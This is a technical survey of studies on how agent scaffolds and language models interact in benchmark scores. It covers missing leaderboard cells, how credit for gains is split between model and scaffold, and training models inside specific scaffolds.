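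A token limit can turn a difference in token use into a difference in score. Without a limit, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved about 83% of the larger set in all three scaffolds. When Liu and Han counted every attempt in which the agent wrote more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure, the scores fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. The agents ran without this limit, and they might have written fewer tokens under a real one.

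Dickson also describes a comparison by researchers at Berkeley and Arena, in which seven models ran in Claude Code, Codex and pi on 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Changing the scaffold moved success rates by a few points but multiplied costs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that the best pairing of model and scaffold solved 97.8% of its attempts on one benchmark, which left little room for scores there to differ. They also describe a comparison in which Claude Code got the discount for reading stored text on almost none of its input, while the other scaffolds got it on 56% to 85% of theirs. They attribute this to the whole route from the scaffold to the model's provider, so a measured cost may not carry over to a company that connects its agents differently.

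### Why a small average effect leaves room for an interaction

A scaffold's main effect can be near zero because its gains with some models cancel its losses with others, as on Liu and Han's hard set. Averaged over seven models, mini-SWE-agent leads OpenCode by 1.1 points (95% interval −1.4 to 3.7), but with individual models it ranges from 14.4 points behind to 6.7 points ahead.

They tested directly whether the scaffold's effect differs between models, using Cochran's Q:

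Q = sum over models of (model's difference − weighted average difference)² / (standard error of the model's difference)²

The weighted average gives more weight to models with more precise results. If the true difference were the same for every model, Q would average the number of models minus one. For mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the larger set, the figures in the table above give a Q of about 34 with four models. Chance alone would give an average of 3 and a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time, so the scaffold's effect differs between models. The evidence of an interaction is weaker for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent (p = 0.06 on the larger set and 0.10 on the hard one). Liu and Han treat these p-values as approximate because all the models attempted the same tasks.

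Two scaffolds can be equivalent within a five-point margin for each of two models and still interact with the model, because the two differences can be almost ten points apart. Claude Code trails mini-SWE-agent by 1.8 points with Qwen3.6 and leads it by 2.0 with Opus 5.5. Both differences are within the margin, but the interaction is 3.8 points, and its rough 90% interval, from 0.4 to 7.2, extends beyond the margin.

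Starace's experiment on GAIA tested directly for an interaction between model and scaffold and found one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports the interaction's share of variance, which is slightly larger than the scaffold's, but no significance test. Vats and Golev compared scaffolds only within each model.

The choice of models, tasks and scaffolds also limits how far the small effects generalise. The two models that Vats and Golev used were only 4 to 10 points apart, and the three in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* all solved at least 84% of the tasks in every scaffold. The reversals on Terminal-Bench 4 came from much harder tasks. Results also vary among coding scaffolds. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared Codex, OpenHands and pi with mini-SWE-agent, using four models on 58 chains of coding tasks. By the 95% intervals, the other scaffold was worse than mini-SWE-agent in five of the twelve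 comparisons and better in none. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke existing tests in 26% of chains with mini-SWE-agent and in 36% to 62% with the three larger scaffolds.

All these scaffolds let the model run commands, read the results and try again, and most of the models can take in long conversations. Scaffolds matter more when either condition fails. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the model could take in only a small amount of text at once. Changing the scaffold raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72, and three other models also improved. An average over scaffolds that all handle long conversations well would not include such an effect.

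## What re-analyses of public leaderboards show

Public leaderboards hold more configurations than any of these experiments, and anyone can re-analyse them cheaply. But their operators didn't design them as factorial experiments. They run the configurations that interest them or that they can afford, so most leaderboards lack results for many combinations of model and scaffold.

Several studies use the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a research group at Princeton University. Its founding paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reports 21,730 attempts by nine models. HAL covers nine benchmarks, including GAIA, CORE-Bench Hard (the most difficult version of CORE-Bench), and a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. On most benchmarks, it runs models in two or three scaffolds. One is HAL Generalist, a general scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. The others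 are usually built for that benchmark.

### The missing cells

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a later copy of HAL with 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. These are their counts for five of the benchmarks and for all nine:

| Benchmark | Models | Scaffolds | Possible pairs | Pairs that ran |
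|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 21 | 2 | 42 | 34 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 3 | 102 | 56 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 17 | 3 | 51 | 37 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 | 48 | 26 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 13 | 2 | 26 | 14 |
| All nine benchmarks | 54 | 13 | 438 | 287 |

About a third of the possible model-scaffold pairs are missing, and the gaps matter more on some benchmarks than on others. USACO has 14 pairs among 13 models, so only one model ran in both scaffolds, which provides no evidence about interactions. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two models ran in both, enough to estimate one interaction. On GAIA, 13 models ran in both.

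HAL also has gaps across benchmarks, since 11 of its 13 scaffolds were each run on only one. When one of these scaffolds scores low, the benchmark may be hard or the scaffold may be poor. The only way to tell which is to compare the scaffold with another on the same benchmark, and for most benchmarks that other scaffold is HAL Generalist.

Cost is one reason the leaderboards have gaps. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, calculates that one run of GAIA on HAL costs a median of $140 and as much as $2,829. Statistical methods can estimate the missing results from the others, but Hardy and colleagues warn that these estimates don't correct for selective choices about what to run.

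### Whether scaffolds explain more than models

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, used HAL's results for 18 models to ask whether models or scaffolds account for more of the variation in performance. Claude Opus carried out the data analysis under their direction. They began with a regression that predicts each configuration's score from the benchmark and the price of the run:

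log-odds of score = benchmark + slope × log(price)

This regression had an adjusted R-squared of 0.519. R-squared is the fraction of the variance that a regression accounts for, and the adjustment corrects for the slight improvement in fit that extra terms always bring. Gundlach and colleagues then refitted the regression twice, once with a term for each model and once with a term for each scaffold. The scaffold terms raised the adjusted R-squared more than the model terms did, so they concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do.

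The comparison favours scaffolds because a scaffold that ran on one benchmark has a term that only needs to fit that benchmark, while a model that ran on eight has a single term that must fit all eight. If a model is good at science and poor at web browsing, its term averages the two, and the regression leaves the difference between them unexplained.

Controlling for price also changes what the regression measures. The price of a run depends on the developer's price per token and on how many tokens the scaffold makes the model use. If better models cost more, the price term absorbs some of their advantage before the model terms enter the regression. It also absorbs some of the gain from a scaffold that raises scores by using more tokens. The result therefore describes how well configurations perform for their price, and a regression without the price term might give a different answer.

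Gundlach and colleagues report that the shares of variance barely change whether the model terms or the scaffold terms enter the regression first, because the two overlap little. The gain credited to each can still depend on which is changed first, as in Liu's four cells. The regression also has no interaction term, so it counts sign reversals as unexplained variation.

How much a scaffold appears to help also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues point out that most of their results are relative to HAL Generalist, and that many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. In their strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched HAL Generalist's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. But they compare the best trade-offs between price and accuracy that each scaffold achieves with any model, so part of that saving may come from using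 a different model.

Hardy and colleagues fitted a fuller statistical model to the individual attempts in HAL, with terms for benchmarks, tasks, models, scaffolds and the interactions between them, but not for price. They found about even odds that models vary more than scaffolds. In log-odds, the standard deviation between models is 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.07. The standard deviation between scaffolds is almost the same, at 0.79, but its interval runs from 0.06 to 1.74. On a task that an average scaffold solves half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better would solve it 69% of the time. At the two ends of the scaffold interval, that figure would be 51% or 85%. HAL has too few scaffolds, on too few benchmarks each, to determine which factor matters more.

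### Rankings in two scaffolds

Gundlach and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to compare how the same models rank in two different scaffolds. On GAIA, tau between HAL Generalist and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research was 0.17. The chance that a randomly chosen pair of models has the same order in both rankings is (1 + tau)/2, or about 58% here, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. Open Deep Research made some models both cheaper and more accurate, and made others worse.

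Other benchmarks gave different results. On SciCode, the models ranked in nearly the same order in different scaffolds. On ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of data analysis in science, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made models more accurate and cheaper to run. In their main text, Gundlach and colleagues report substantial reordering of models on most benchmarks, while in their appendix they report that most pairs of scaffolds preserve the ranking moderately well.

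Noise lowers these correlations even where the scaffolds don't interact with the models. HAL ran most configurations only once, so some models will have swapped places by luck. If 13 models ran in both GAIA scaffolds, as Hardy and colleagues' counts imply, tau for two unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.2. A tau of 0.17 is therefore compatible with either no agreement or moderate agreement.

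*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks with a simulated user, and its scores ranged from 53% to 73% depending on the scaffold. An unchanged repeat of one run scored 87%, up from 73%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents attempt each of 89 tasks at least five times, the blog post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* found that 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring agents were statistical noise.

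Gundlach and colleagues merged some reasoning settings. When a model had run in the same scaffold at both a high setting and an unspecified one, they kept the better run. Merging fills some gaps, but it means a comparison between scaffolds may also include a change in reasoning effort.

### The CORE-Bench case

The most striking result of Gundlach and colleagues is a negative rank correlation on CORE-Bench Hard between Claude Code and CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for that benchmark. It rests on at most four models, because HAL ran Claude Code with only four, all from Anthropic. The leaderboard's pages *Claude Code*, *CORE Agent* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* give these scores and total costs for three of them:

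| 45 tasks | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% ($169) | 77.8% ($87) | +35.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% ($92) | 62.2% ($68) | +17.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% ($412) | 42.2% ($332) | −8.9 |

Claude Code cost less than CORE-Agent with all three models, but it raised the scores of only the two newer ones. The models rank in the opposite order in the two scaffolds. Chance would reverse the order of three models one time in six, so the reversal is weak evidence on its own.

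The sizes of the changes are stronger evidence. Switching to Claude Code changed Opus 4.5's score by 44 points more than Opus 4.1's, with a sampling error of about 14 points on that difference. Opus 4.1's score fell by only four tasks, which could be luck. So Claude Code almost certainly suited Opus 4.5 better than it suited Opus 4.1, but whether it made Opus 4.1 worse is uncertain. The comparison for Sonnet 4.5 is less clean because its CORE-Agent run used a high reasoning setting and the leaderboard lists no setting for its Claude Code run.

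Hardy and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they estimate that scaffolds rank models more consistently on CORE-Bench Hard than on any of the other eight benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected agreement between the rankings in two randomly chosen scaffolds is 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard. The lowest estimate is 0.15, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.58, for Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. But the estimate for CORE-Bench Hard draws on 34 models, most of which never ran in Claude Code. These models also differ widely in ability, and the weakest entries solve about 4% of the tasks, according to the leaderboard's page *CORE-Bench Hard*. Scaffolds can agree that Opus 4.5 is better than a model that solves 4% and still disagree about which of Anthropic's models is best.

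The original benchmark also had faults. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, report that the programmer Nicholas Carlini submitted a Claude Code scaffold whose accuracy was close to 100% once some grading errors had been corrected by hand. They went on to find errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20 tasks, which let an agent find the answer without reproducing the paper. Their corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. They ran several models in more than one scaffold:

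| Tasks solved (of 39) | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Native scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 32 | 32 | 35 (Claude Code) |
| Opus 4.6 | 39 | 32 | 36 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 33 | 37 (Codex) |

On the corrected tasks, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent with Opus 4.5 shrinks from 16 tasks to three. The two versions have different tasks and graders, so the scores don't show which change shrank the gap. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent leads by three tasks.

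The interaction between model and scaffold is larger in the new table than in the old one. CORE-Agent solves all 39 tasks with Opus 4.6 but only 20 with GPT-5.4, while in OpenCode the two models are one task apart. Someone who had tested both models only in CORE-Agent would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was poor at reproducing research, although it solves 37 tasks in Codex.

Differences in reasoning settings also complicate these comparisons. GPT-5.4 ran at medium effort in CORE-Agent and Codex but at high effort in OpenCode. The difference in effort probably explains little of the gap, because GPT-5.4 solved only one more task in Codex at high effort than at medium. The Claude models ran without extended reasoning in CORE-Agent but with it in Claude Code. Nadgir and colleagues did not run GPT-5.4 in Claude Code or the Claude models in Codex, so we can't tell from the table whether the native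 scaffolds are better in general or only with their own developers' models. Joint training, which the next section covers, is one possible reason they might work better with those models.

### A study that finds stable rankings

Ndzomga finds that scores shift when the scaffold changes but the rank order stays stable, which seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion. The study covers 33 scaffolds and over 70 model configurations on seven of HAL's benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.0. To save money, Ndzomga proposes running new agents on only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly all agents solve or fail do little to distinguish better agents from worse ones. This cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%.

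To test whether a smaller set of tasks still works for a new scaffold, Ndzomga held out all the agents that used one scaffold, chose tasks using only the other agents, and compared how the held-out agents ranked on those tasks and on the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, tau averaged 0.80, which means 90% of pairs of agents kept their order. Predictions of the full scores were less accurate, explaining 65% of the variance when the scaffold was new, compared with 90% when agents with the same scaffold could be used to fit the predictions.

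Both rankings in this test come from the same runs. Each agent keeps its model and its scaffold, and only the set of tasks changes. The test never asks whether a model that leads in one scaffold also leads in another. An invented example shows the difference:

| Invented scores (%) | Scaffold A, all tasks | Scaffold A, chosen tasks | Scaffold B, all tasks | Scaffold B, chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
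| Model X | 60 | 66 | 40 | 47 |
| Model Y | 50 | 55 | 55 | 61 |

The four configurations rank in the same order on the chosen tasks as on all tasks, so Ndzomga's test would show perfect stability. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison would show a complete reversal on the same leaderboard, because model X leads in scaffold A and model Y leads in scaffold B.

Some of the stability also follows from the design, because the chosen tasks are part of the full benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, random sets of tasks of the same size preserved the ranking as well as the recommended tasks did, with an average correlation of 0.98 for each. On several other benchmarks, the recommended tasks did better than random ones.

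In an appendix, Ndzomga makes the broader claim, treating a model's average score in earlier scaffolds as a predictor of its score in a new one and arguing that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. This is plausible for models that are far apart in strength, but the experiment in the methods section doesn't test it. Ndzomga also acknowledges that scaffolds tuned to particular models interact with them, and suggests that there may be too few such scaffolds to change the overall ranking.

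### Ranking models and ranking configurations

Hardy and colleagues measured both kinds of stability on the same data. They used generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to estimate how much a test score depends on the person tested and how much on the particular questions and examiners. Reliability here is the share of the variance between the things being ranked, from 0 to 1, that would persist if the test were repeated under other conditions of the same kind.

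For a single benchmark, where each term is a variance in log-odds:

reliability of model ranking = model / (model + model×task / tasks + model×scaffold / scaffolds + residual / (tasks × scaffolds))

reliability of configuration ranking = system / (system + (model×task + scaffold×task + residual) / tasks)

where system = model + scaffold + model×scaffold

"Tasks" and "scaffolds" are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds in the test. The first formula treats the interaction between model and scaffold as error, because it makes the best-looking model depend on the scaffold. The second treats it as part of the intended measurement, because a buyer of a complete agent benefits when its model and scaffold work well together.

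On HAL's nine benchmarks, reliability ranges from 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking configurations, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. A public leaderboard can therefore rank its entries very reliably and still be a poor guide to which model is best.

The first formula also shows why a longer benchmark may not help. Adding tasks shrinks the two terms divided by the number of tasks, but not the interaction between model and scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The gain would be at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks.

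When Hardy and colleagues pooled all nine benchmarks, they separated the interaction into a part that is the same on every benchmark and a part specific to each. The specific part was larger, with a standard deviation of 0.55 against 0.36. A scaffold that suits a model on one benchmark may therefore not suit it on another, as Li and colleagues found for four of their five models. Putting their central estimates into the pooled version of the formula gives these reliabilities for ranking models, if the number of tasks were unlimited:

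| Reliability of model ranking | One scaffold | Four scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Nine benchmarks | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The table is only a rough guide, because the interval for the general part of the interaction runs from 0.05 to 0.61. It does suggest that money for ranking models should go to more benchmarks and scaffolds before more tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, while the whole of HAL cost over $47,000.

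The estimate of each model's general ability, averaged over scaffolds and benchmarks, was also compared with model rankings on four agent benchmarks outside HAL. It matched them more closely than a simple average of HAL scores did, with a mean tau of 0.79 against 0.46. Each comparison had only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was statistically significant. The result is still some evidence that a model has a typical strength across scaffolds, even though its share of any particular gain is not fixed.

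The pooled analysis also found that scaffolds affect which tasks get solved. Scaffolds probably differed more than models in how they did on particular tasks (84% probability). Liu and Han saw little sign of this in their coding experiment, where changing the scaffold altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. Both results may be right, because Liu and Han's three scaffolds all let the model work through a command line, whereas HAL compares a general scaffold with ones built for particular tasks.

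### Spreads without directions

Some published results give only the size of a scaffold's effect on each model. For example, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Read as percentage points, these figures show that the scaffold matters for both models, but they aren't enough to calculate the interaction. If the same two scaffolds produced both differences, the interaction would be 4 points if one scaffold was better for both models, and 26 points if each model did better with a different one. In the second case, the same switch would help one model and hurt the other. Epoch AI's post doesn't identify the scaffolds or which one was better for each model.

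Epoch AI also describes a third factor that leaderboards often leave uncontrolled, the service through which the scaffold reaches the model. The company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. In Epoch AI's tests of open models, some providers cut replies short or returned empty ones. When two leaderboard entries use different providers, the providers may account for part of the apparent difference between their scaffolds.

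### Three cells out of four on ARC-AGI-3

A single missing score can be enough to prevent a division of credit between model and scaffold. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard scaffold, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reportedly scored 7.8% in the Standard scaffold, but its score in the Provider Adapter is missing.

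From Sol in the Standard scaffold to Astra in the adapter, the score rises by 92.1 points. If the model changes first, it accounts for 54.9 points, or 60% of the gain, and the adapter for the other 37.2. Calculating the split in the other order requires Sol's score in the adapter. The three known scores are compatible with very different values for it:

| Assumption about the adapter | Sol's score in the adapter | Model's credit if the adapter comes first |
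|---|---|---|
| It does nothing for Sol | 7.8% | 92.1 points (100%) |
| It adds as many points for Sol as for Astra | 45.0% | 54.9 points (60%) |
| It adds as much log-odds for Sol as for Astra | about 98% | about 2 points (2%) |

The second and third rows both assume that the model and the adapter don't interact, but on different scales. The third is sensitive to small changes in Astra's score because log-odds change very quickly near 100%. If Astra had scored 99.5% in the adapter instead of 99.9%, the third row would put Sol at 91%. The Shapley value also depends on Sol's missing score in the adapter. Only running Sol in the adapter could show which row is closest to the truth.

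## Training experiments and the moving line between model and scaffold

The comparisons so far treat a model as a finished set of parameters, or weights, that can be moved between scaffolds, but developers can also train a model inside a scaffold. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and reinforcement learning makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The scaffold determines what the model reads and which actions it can take, so the weights adapt to that scaffold. Some of the gain that people credit to the new model therefore comes from the scaffold's design, and some of the scaffold's benefit may be limited to the model trained in it.

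### Reinforcement learning through unmodified scaffolds

Training software often requires engineers to rewrite a scaffold to fit it. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by intercepting the calls that every scaffold makes to its model. The scaffold runs unchanged, except for a setting that sends its requests to a relay program. The relay passes each request to the model in training, records the exact tokens the model generates and their probabilities, and returns the reply in the format the scaffold expects. When the attempt ends, tests of the agent's code determine the reward. Training then adjusts the model only on the tokens it generated, not on text the scaffold inserted, such as tool results.

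Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, separately in four scaffolds. Each run made one pass through 293 programming tasks, with 16 attempts per task. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training and test scaffold | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8 | 26.4 | 22.6 | 2.21 |
| pi | 34.2 | 40.4 | 6.2 | 0.27 |
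| Claude Code | 29.8 | 34.6 | 4.8 | 0.22 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6 | 35.2 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

Training in Codex produced the largest gain on either scale, but much of the 22.6 points probably came from the model learning to operate Codex rather than learning to program. The untrained model solved about a third of the tasks in pi and in Qwen Code, its native scaffold, so it already had programming skills that it could not use in Codex. Xu and colleagues attribute the low start to Codex's unfamiliar tools, context management and way of submitting a fix. Even after training, the model solved fewer tasks in Codex than the untrained model solved in any of the other three scaffolds.

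The gain in Qwen Code is well within run-to-run variation. Xu and colleagues also trained only once in each scaffold, so a second training run might give somewhat different gains.

Each training run produced its own weights, so the scores after training come from four different models. The 14-point gap between pi and Codex therefore combines the effects of the training scaffold and the test scaffold. Xu and colleagues tested each trained model only in the scaffold it was trained in, so their scores can't separate the two effects.

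Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, used a similar method to train a larger Qwen model in three scaffolds. The model gained 5.8 points in Claude Code (from 62.4%), 6.4 in OpenHands (from 64.0%) and 9.4 in OpenCode (from 57.2%). The scaffold with the lowest starting score again had the largest gain. These gains are based on the highest score reached during training, which depends partly on luck. In OpenHands, the score rose 4.8 points from the first to the last of 26 evaluations.

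The scaffold also affected how much the model learned to write. With the same starting model, tasks and context limit, its average output per attempt rose from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens in OpenHands, but only from about 41,000 to 51,000 in Claude Code. OpenHands also influenced the training data for the other two scaffolds. Du and colleagues chose the 2,699 training tasks by having another Qwen model attempt each candidate four times in OpenHands and keeping those it solved one to three times.

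### Whether a training gain carries over to another scaffold

Du and colleagues also ran KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, a coding model that the KwaiKAT team trained from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, beside the model it came from:

| SWE-bench Verified (%) | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.4 | 63.4 | 60.6 |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev | 67.0 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| Gain from further training | −0.4 | +3.4 | +4.2 |

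KAT-Coder's developers report results in Claude Code. Du and colleagues point out that the gain there disappears in OpenHands, and conclude that a gain made in one scaffold may not carry over to another. But the gain did carry over to OpenCode, where it is slightly larger than in Claude Code. The gains in Claude Code and OpenHands differ by 3.8 points, with a standard error of about three if the scores vary as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found, so the evidence that the gain depends on which of these two scaffolds is used is weak.

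*CoTrace* (2026) compared a base model with two trained versions, one of which had learned by imitating examples. In mini-SWE-agent, the base model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and the imitation-trained version solved 24.7%. With its weights unchanged, the imitation-trained version solved 35.0% in the scaffold that CoTrace had developed alongside it, and attempts that ended without any code change fell from 155 to 64. The base model also did better in its own adapted scaffold, so imitation may not have helped, but most of the apparent ten-point drop depended on the test scaffold.

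### Guidance during training and guidance added afterwards

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, deliberately varied the training scaffold. Their agents did household chores, such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer, in a text simulation called ALFWorld. The agents trained on 3,553 tasks and were tested on 274.

The minimal scaffold describes each of 13 tools in one line and reports only the result of each action. The middle scaffold adds a list of the tools that would work at each step. The rich scaffold also explains when each tool can be used and reports what the agent is carrying. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the list of working tools comes from the simulator itself, so an agent outside it could get such a list only after extensive design work or exploration.

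These are the success rates of Qwen2.5 7B, trained with GRPO:

| Success rate (%) | Test in minimal scaffold | Test in rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.4 | 29.0 |
| After training in minimal scaffold | 55.6 | 55.4 |
| After training in rich scaffold | not run | 77.9 |

The rich scaffold adds 21.6 points to the untrained model and nothing to the model trained in the minimal scaffold. Yet the model trained in the rich scaffold scores 22.5 points higher in that scaffold than the model trained in the minimal one. Part of the difference comes from tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp. The untrained model completed 18% of these. After training in the minimal scaffold, it completed none in either scaffold, and after training in the rich one, it completed 86%.

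Kim and colleagues made the same comparison with two model sizes, two training methods and both richer scaffolds. In all eight cases, models trained in the richer scaffold scored higher than models given it only after training, by 3.4 to 22.5 points. The gaps were only 3.4 and 4.7 points for the 7B model trained with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also assigns credit to individual steps. Brief retraining recovered part of the loss. A 3B model trained in the minimal scaffold scored 67.6% in the rich one and 75.9% after 100 more training steps there, while a model trained there from the start scored 82.1%.

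They also changed the tools after training. A mild change renamed them. A stronger one merged the 13 tools into five, so that moving to a drawer required a call to ReceptacleControl with "navigate_to" as its action, where it had previously required a call to Go. In this table the 7B model, again trained with GRPO, ran in the same scaffold for training and testing:

| Success rate (%) | Original tools | Renamed tools | Merged tools | Merged tools, before training |
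|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal scaffold | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 | 13.5 |
| Middle scaffold | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
| Rich scaffold | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 | 35.8 |

With merged tools, the model trained in the minimal scaffold did worse than it had before training. Under GiGPO, it fell from 81.0% to 33.2%, and 81% of its calls had an invalid format. It often invented plausible tool names such as GoTo. The model trained in the rich scaffold fell less, from 86.9% to 69.6%. A smaller experiment in WebShop, a simulated online shop, found a similar pattern.

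Kim and colleagues conclude that training in a rich scaffold makes agents more robust. However, the agents trained in the rich scaffold were also tested in it, and that scaffold raises even an untrained model's score with merged tools from 13.5% to 35.8%. Separating the effect of training from the scaffold's help during the test would require a test in the rich scaffold, with merged tools, of the model trained in the minimal one.

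### Adding a third dimension to the table

The earlier tables identified each cell by its model and scaffold. Training experiments need three labels per cell: the starting model, the scaffold it was trained in (if any), and the scaffold it is tested in.

An analysis that ignores which scaffold a model was trained in can miss an interaction. When Kim and colleagues trained a 7B model in a minimal scaffold, it scored 55.6 in that scaffold and 55.4 in a rich one, so the rich scaffold added nothing. They would have missed this if they had tested each trained model only in its training scaffold. They would have seen training add 48.2 points in the minimal scaffold (from 7.4 to 55.6) and 48.9 in the rich one (from 29.0 to 77.9). The interaction would have been only 0.7 points, and training would have accounted for 68% or 69% of the total gain, depending on whether training or the scaffold was counted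 first.

The Shapley calculation can treat the training scaffold as a separate factor. Going from 7.4 to 77.9 involves three upgrades: training the model at all, using the rich scaffold during training, and using it during the test. Three upgrades have eight combinations. The choice of training scaffold makes no difference without training, so only six of the scores are distinct, and Kim and colleagues measured five. The sixth is the score in the minimal scaffold of the model that trained in the rich one. The credits, in percentage points, depend on it:

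| Assumed value of the missing score | Credit for training | Credit for rich scaffold in training | Credit for rich scaffold in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 (the model is helpless without the rich scaffold) | 36.8 | −0.5 | 34.3 |
| 55.6 (the same as after training in the minimal scaffold) | 44.8 | 7.5 | 18.2 |
| 77.9 (the model no longer needs the rich scaffold) | 48.5 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

Running the missing test would show which of these rows is correct, but not whether to credit the effect in the middle column to the model or the scaffold. A company that sells the model could credit it to the model because the effect is in the weights, while the engineers who wrote the tool descriptions could credit it to the scaffold. With the values in the second row, the model's share is 74% if the effect is credited to the model and 64% if it is credited to the scaffold.

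For a single starting model and training method, the three studies fill these parts of the table:

| Study | Possible cells | Cells filled | Which cells are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 20 | 8 | every trained model outside its training scaffold |
| Du and colleagues | 12 | 6 | every trained model outside its training scaffold |
| Kim and colleagues | 12 | 8 | models trained in the middle or rich scaffold, tested in the other two |

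Chandradevan and colleagues tested combinations of trained and untrained models in different roles, but always in one scaffold. Testing the missing combinations would require no further training. Du and colleagues have published their trained models, so other researchers could test the six that are missing. Du and colleagues also plan to train one model across several scaffolds at once, which would add another training condition to compare.

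### Scaffolds tuned to one model

The dependence also arises when the weights stay fixed and an optimiser, usually another language model, rewrites the scaffold to suit the model. *VERSE* (2026) took ten scaffolds evolved around a small model on programming tasks and ran them with a different model. On average, the scaffolds gave the new model almost no benefit. Fixes for errors that many models make, such as wrong quotation marks in shell commands, carried over, but fixes for the small model's own habits did not.

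Other tuned scaffolds transfer better. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a scaffold optimised with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the smaller Haiku 4.5's score on GAIA2 from 30.0% to 35.6%, averaged over three runs. Both models come from Anthropic and may behave similarly, which would make transfer easier, but the experiment did not test this.

A scaffold tuned with one model can also fail with another simply because the new model writes more. One scaffold in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) adds the agent's entire notes to the conversation at every turn. This worked with the terse model used for tuning, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a wordier model, filled its context window and returned no answer on 99 of 372 tasks at high reasoning effort.

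Training a model can make it lose its fit with a scaffold even if the scaffold doesn't change. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports that this can happen when a weaker model, using a scaffold tuned for it, learns by imitating an expert's complete attempts. Correcting the model only at particular points in its own attempts preserved the fit. *VACE* (2026) alternates between training the model and revising the scaffold. It tests each proposed revision with the newly trained weights before keeping it, which is a useful safeguard because training can change the fit.

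### The joint-optimisation hypothesis

Gundlach and colleagues speculate that developers gain an advantage by optimising model and scaffold together. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to Claude. Outsiders can't do either as easily, because they lack access to the weights and training a comparable model costs too much. If the advantage is large, Claude may work less well in other companies' scaffolds, and a new version of Claude could lower scores in those scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues expect this to concentrate the industry. A thief who stole only the weights or only the scaffold would also get less than the full performance.

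They say that their data can't show that Anthropic already benefits this way. The leaderboard they used ran Claude Code only with Anthropic's models, so Claude Code's high scores could come from a good scaffold, good models or a good fit between them. The leaderboard also doesn't list which scaffold each model trained in. Results from pairing models with their own developers' scaffolds don't consistently support the hypothesis either. Li and colleagues found that Codex was never GPT's best scaffold, and in Ramp's data, Opus 5.5 did no worse with only a shell.

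A direct test would train two copies of the same model, each in a different scaffold, and then evaluate each copy in both scaffolds. If the hypothesis is right, each copy will do better in the scaffold it was trained in than expected from the average scores for each copy and each scaffold. Only Anthropic could run this test on Claude.

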